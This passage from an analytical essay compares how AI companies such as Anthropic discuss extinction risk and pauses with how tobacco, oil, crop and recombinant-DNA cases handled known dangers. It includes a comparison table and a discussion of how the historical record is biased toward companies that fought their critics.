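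Warnings can also help sell AI. Smokers had no reason to want a cigarette more because it caused cancer, but a customer may well want an AI system that its maker considers dangerously capable. *The State of AI* argues that extinction was an unusually easy subject for Anthropic to discuss, because its warnings set it apart from competitors, until a share offering required it to put them in a legal document. According to the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning in November when its training delay made headlines. The post concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the news, though investors didn't seem to mind the delay.

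Denial is also harder for AI companies because some of their employees discuss the risk publicly. Exxon's scientists published their findings in journals that few of its customers read, and the public learned of Meta's research from a leak. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was still leading alignment research at the company when The State of AI reported his comments.

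An AI company could try to control such employees, as Meta's former researchers say Meta did, but it would risk losing them to a competitor. Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Even so, competition for staff gives AI companies a reason to be candid that cigarette makers didn't have.

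### Why they may resist stopping more strongly

When campaigners ask an AI company to stop, however, competition gives it a reason to refuse. A cigarette maker that stopped would have lost its customers to other brands, but politicians in Washington didn't worry about another country getting ahead in cigarettes. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He may be right, but the older industries couldn't use this defence. It lets an executive fully agree with critics about the danger and still refuse to do what they ask.

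A company's response also depends on how much it is asked to do. ExxonMobil gave its investors a report on climate policy, but sued two of them over a proposal for faster cuts in emissions. For most AI leaders, saying that their technology could cause extinction would only repeat earlier statements. Promising a conditional pause would limit their future choices, and an immediate halt would threaten the business their investors have funded. Berg's group accepted a halt in 1974, but they were mostly university scientists who gave up certain experiments for seven months. Harrison thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested heavily, and suggests that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research.

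The table gives a rough judgement of how each difference should affect AI leaders. "Less" means the difference should make them less defensive than the people under pressure in the older case. The last two columns cover agreeing to a conditional pause, and the others cover discussing the risk of extinction.

| Older case | Earlier admission | Harm still to come | Legal exposure | Danger as advertising | Staff belief | Competition | Size of demand |
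|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Less | Less | Less | Less | Less | More | More |
| Oil | Less | Similar | Less | Less | Less | More | Similar |
| Recombinant DNA | Similar | Similar | More | Less | Similar | More | More |
| Modified crops | Less | Similar | Unclear | Less | Less | More | Less |
| Social media | Less | Less | Less | Less | Less | More | More |

AI leaders have more reason to fear lawsuits than Berg's group did, because the group had no customers who might sue. European campaigners' demand on Monsanto was larger than a conditional pause. They wanted its crops off the market, while an AI company that paused could keep selling its existing models.

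Most of the differences in the table make it easier for AI leaders to discuss extinction than it was for older industries to discuss their dangers, and competition makes it harder for AI leaders to stop developing the technology. Counting the differences doesn't show their overall effect, because one strong influence can outweigh several weak ones. For decades, fear of lawsuits was probably enough on its own to stop tobacco executives from admitting that smoking was addictive.

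### What the historical record leaves out

Historians know most about the companies that fought public pressure, because companies that quietly admitted a danger gave nobody a reason to demand their memos. Documents from tobacco companies, Exxon and Meta became public largely because somebody accused the companies of deception and then leaked their files or took them to court.

The documents available to historians can exaggerate how often companies fight their critics. Suppose campaigners write privately to 100 companies about a hazard. Forty agree to disclose it, 50 ignore the letter and 10 fight back. Years later, historians can get documents from eight of the companies that fought, five that ignored the letter and two that agreed. More than half the companies in this sample fought back, compared with one in ten of all the companies contacted.

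People also forget small successes, such as a letter that persuaded a small manufacturer to change a label, more readily than boycotts of well-known companies. Some complete victories are forgotten too. One of Harrison's readers suggested that when protesters stop a technology early, people later assume it was bound to fail, and Harrison agreed that this was a problem. These omissions make campaigns look less effective than they were, while a survey that picks its cases for their success makes campaigns look more effective.

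Anyone can now read what Exxon's managers wrote to one another in the 1980s, while most of what Altman and Amodei write to their colleagues is still private. That may be part of the reason AI companies look more candid. It would be fairer to compare only their public statements with Exxon's from that decade. AI leaders still look more candid by that measure, since Exxon's executives stressed doubt in public and Amodei stresses danger. But it only became clear later that Exxon's public statements contradicted what it knew privately, and the same could be true of an AI company.

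### Liggett and BP compared with Anthropic

Like Liggett and BP, which broke with their industries in 1997, Anthropic admits a danger while continuing to sell the product. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading.

The resemblance to Liggett doesn't go much further. Liggett was a tiny company close to bankruptcy, and its owner exchanged an admission for protection from lawsuits. Anthropic is an industry leader and has made no such exchange. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave companies open to civil suits, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Both companies helped governments act against their rivals, but Anthropic would have to follow the rules it proposes, whereas the documents Liggett handed over were most dangerous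 to larger companies.

BP is a much better match. John Browne and Amodei each led a large company, described the danger in some detail and rejected drastic limits. Both expected their industries to keep growing and asked for regulation that their companies could accept. Each company also took voluntary steps that left its main business intact. BP set an emissions target, and Anthropic waits 14 days before new models help build their successors.

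BP paid less attention to climate policy after Browne left, which suggests that such steps may not outlast the leader behind them. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Nolan counts Amodei's personal reputation among the notable risks in Anthropic's prospectus, another sign that much depends on him.

The comparison with BP fails in three places:

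1. BP could imagine selling something else. It already had a solar business, as DuPont had its substitutes for CFCs. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for the most capable AI models, so Anthropic can't move gradually into a safer business.
2. BP's products accounted for about 1% of the emissions from human activity, and no oil company could ruin the climate alone. A single AI company might cause a catastrophe with one model. When Amodei admits his company's part in the danger, he is admitting to a good deal more than Browne did.
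3. Anthropic's sacrifices may be larger but are harder to check. Amodei wrote in October that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, the blog that published the sceptical post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for its latest training run, so nobody can confirm the delay. The blog does believe that something was postponed, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Amodei says outside evaluators have begun working inside the company, and they may eventually be able to confirm such claims.

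None of this shows that pressure made Anthropic candid. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, before Anthropic existed, so there is no earlier period of silence to compare with his warnings. Meta would be a better test, because if Zuckerberg began to warn of extinction after a campaign or a change in the law, historians could compare his statements from before and after, as they can with Liggett's.

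### The findings that carry over best and worst

Companies admit a danger more readily than they give up the business that causes it, and this is the historical finding that carries over best to AI. Liggett kept making cigarettes, BP kept drilling, and Shapiro apologised for Monsanto's manner while defending its crops. The pattern doesn't depend on lawsuits or on whether executives are honest, so the differences between AI and the older industries do little to weaken it. It also fits how AI leaders have behaved so far. Several have discussed extinction at length, but none has promised without qualification to pause if certain conditions are met. The main historical exception is Berg's group, whose income didn't depend on the experiments they gave up.

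The finding that lawsuits can force a company to tell the truth carries over least well to AI. Liggett's reversal is probably the clearest historical case of pressure making a company candid, but it came 43 years after the first smoker sued, and it depended on a huge number of people already being sick or dead. Michael Dello, another of Harrison's readers, noted that societies restricted CFCs, fossil fuels and modified crops only after using them, and that waiting that long might be too late with very powerful AI. Harrison agreed that restraint would have to come before such systems were in use.

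Lawsuits could still make AI companies more open about the risk of smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack after which thousands of businesses could sue. For extinction, the closest substitute for victims' lawsuits is securities law, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus before any catastrophe happens. But this gives a company a reason to be open only if it wants to sell shares to the public.
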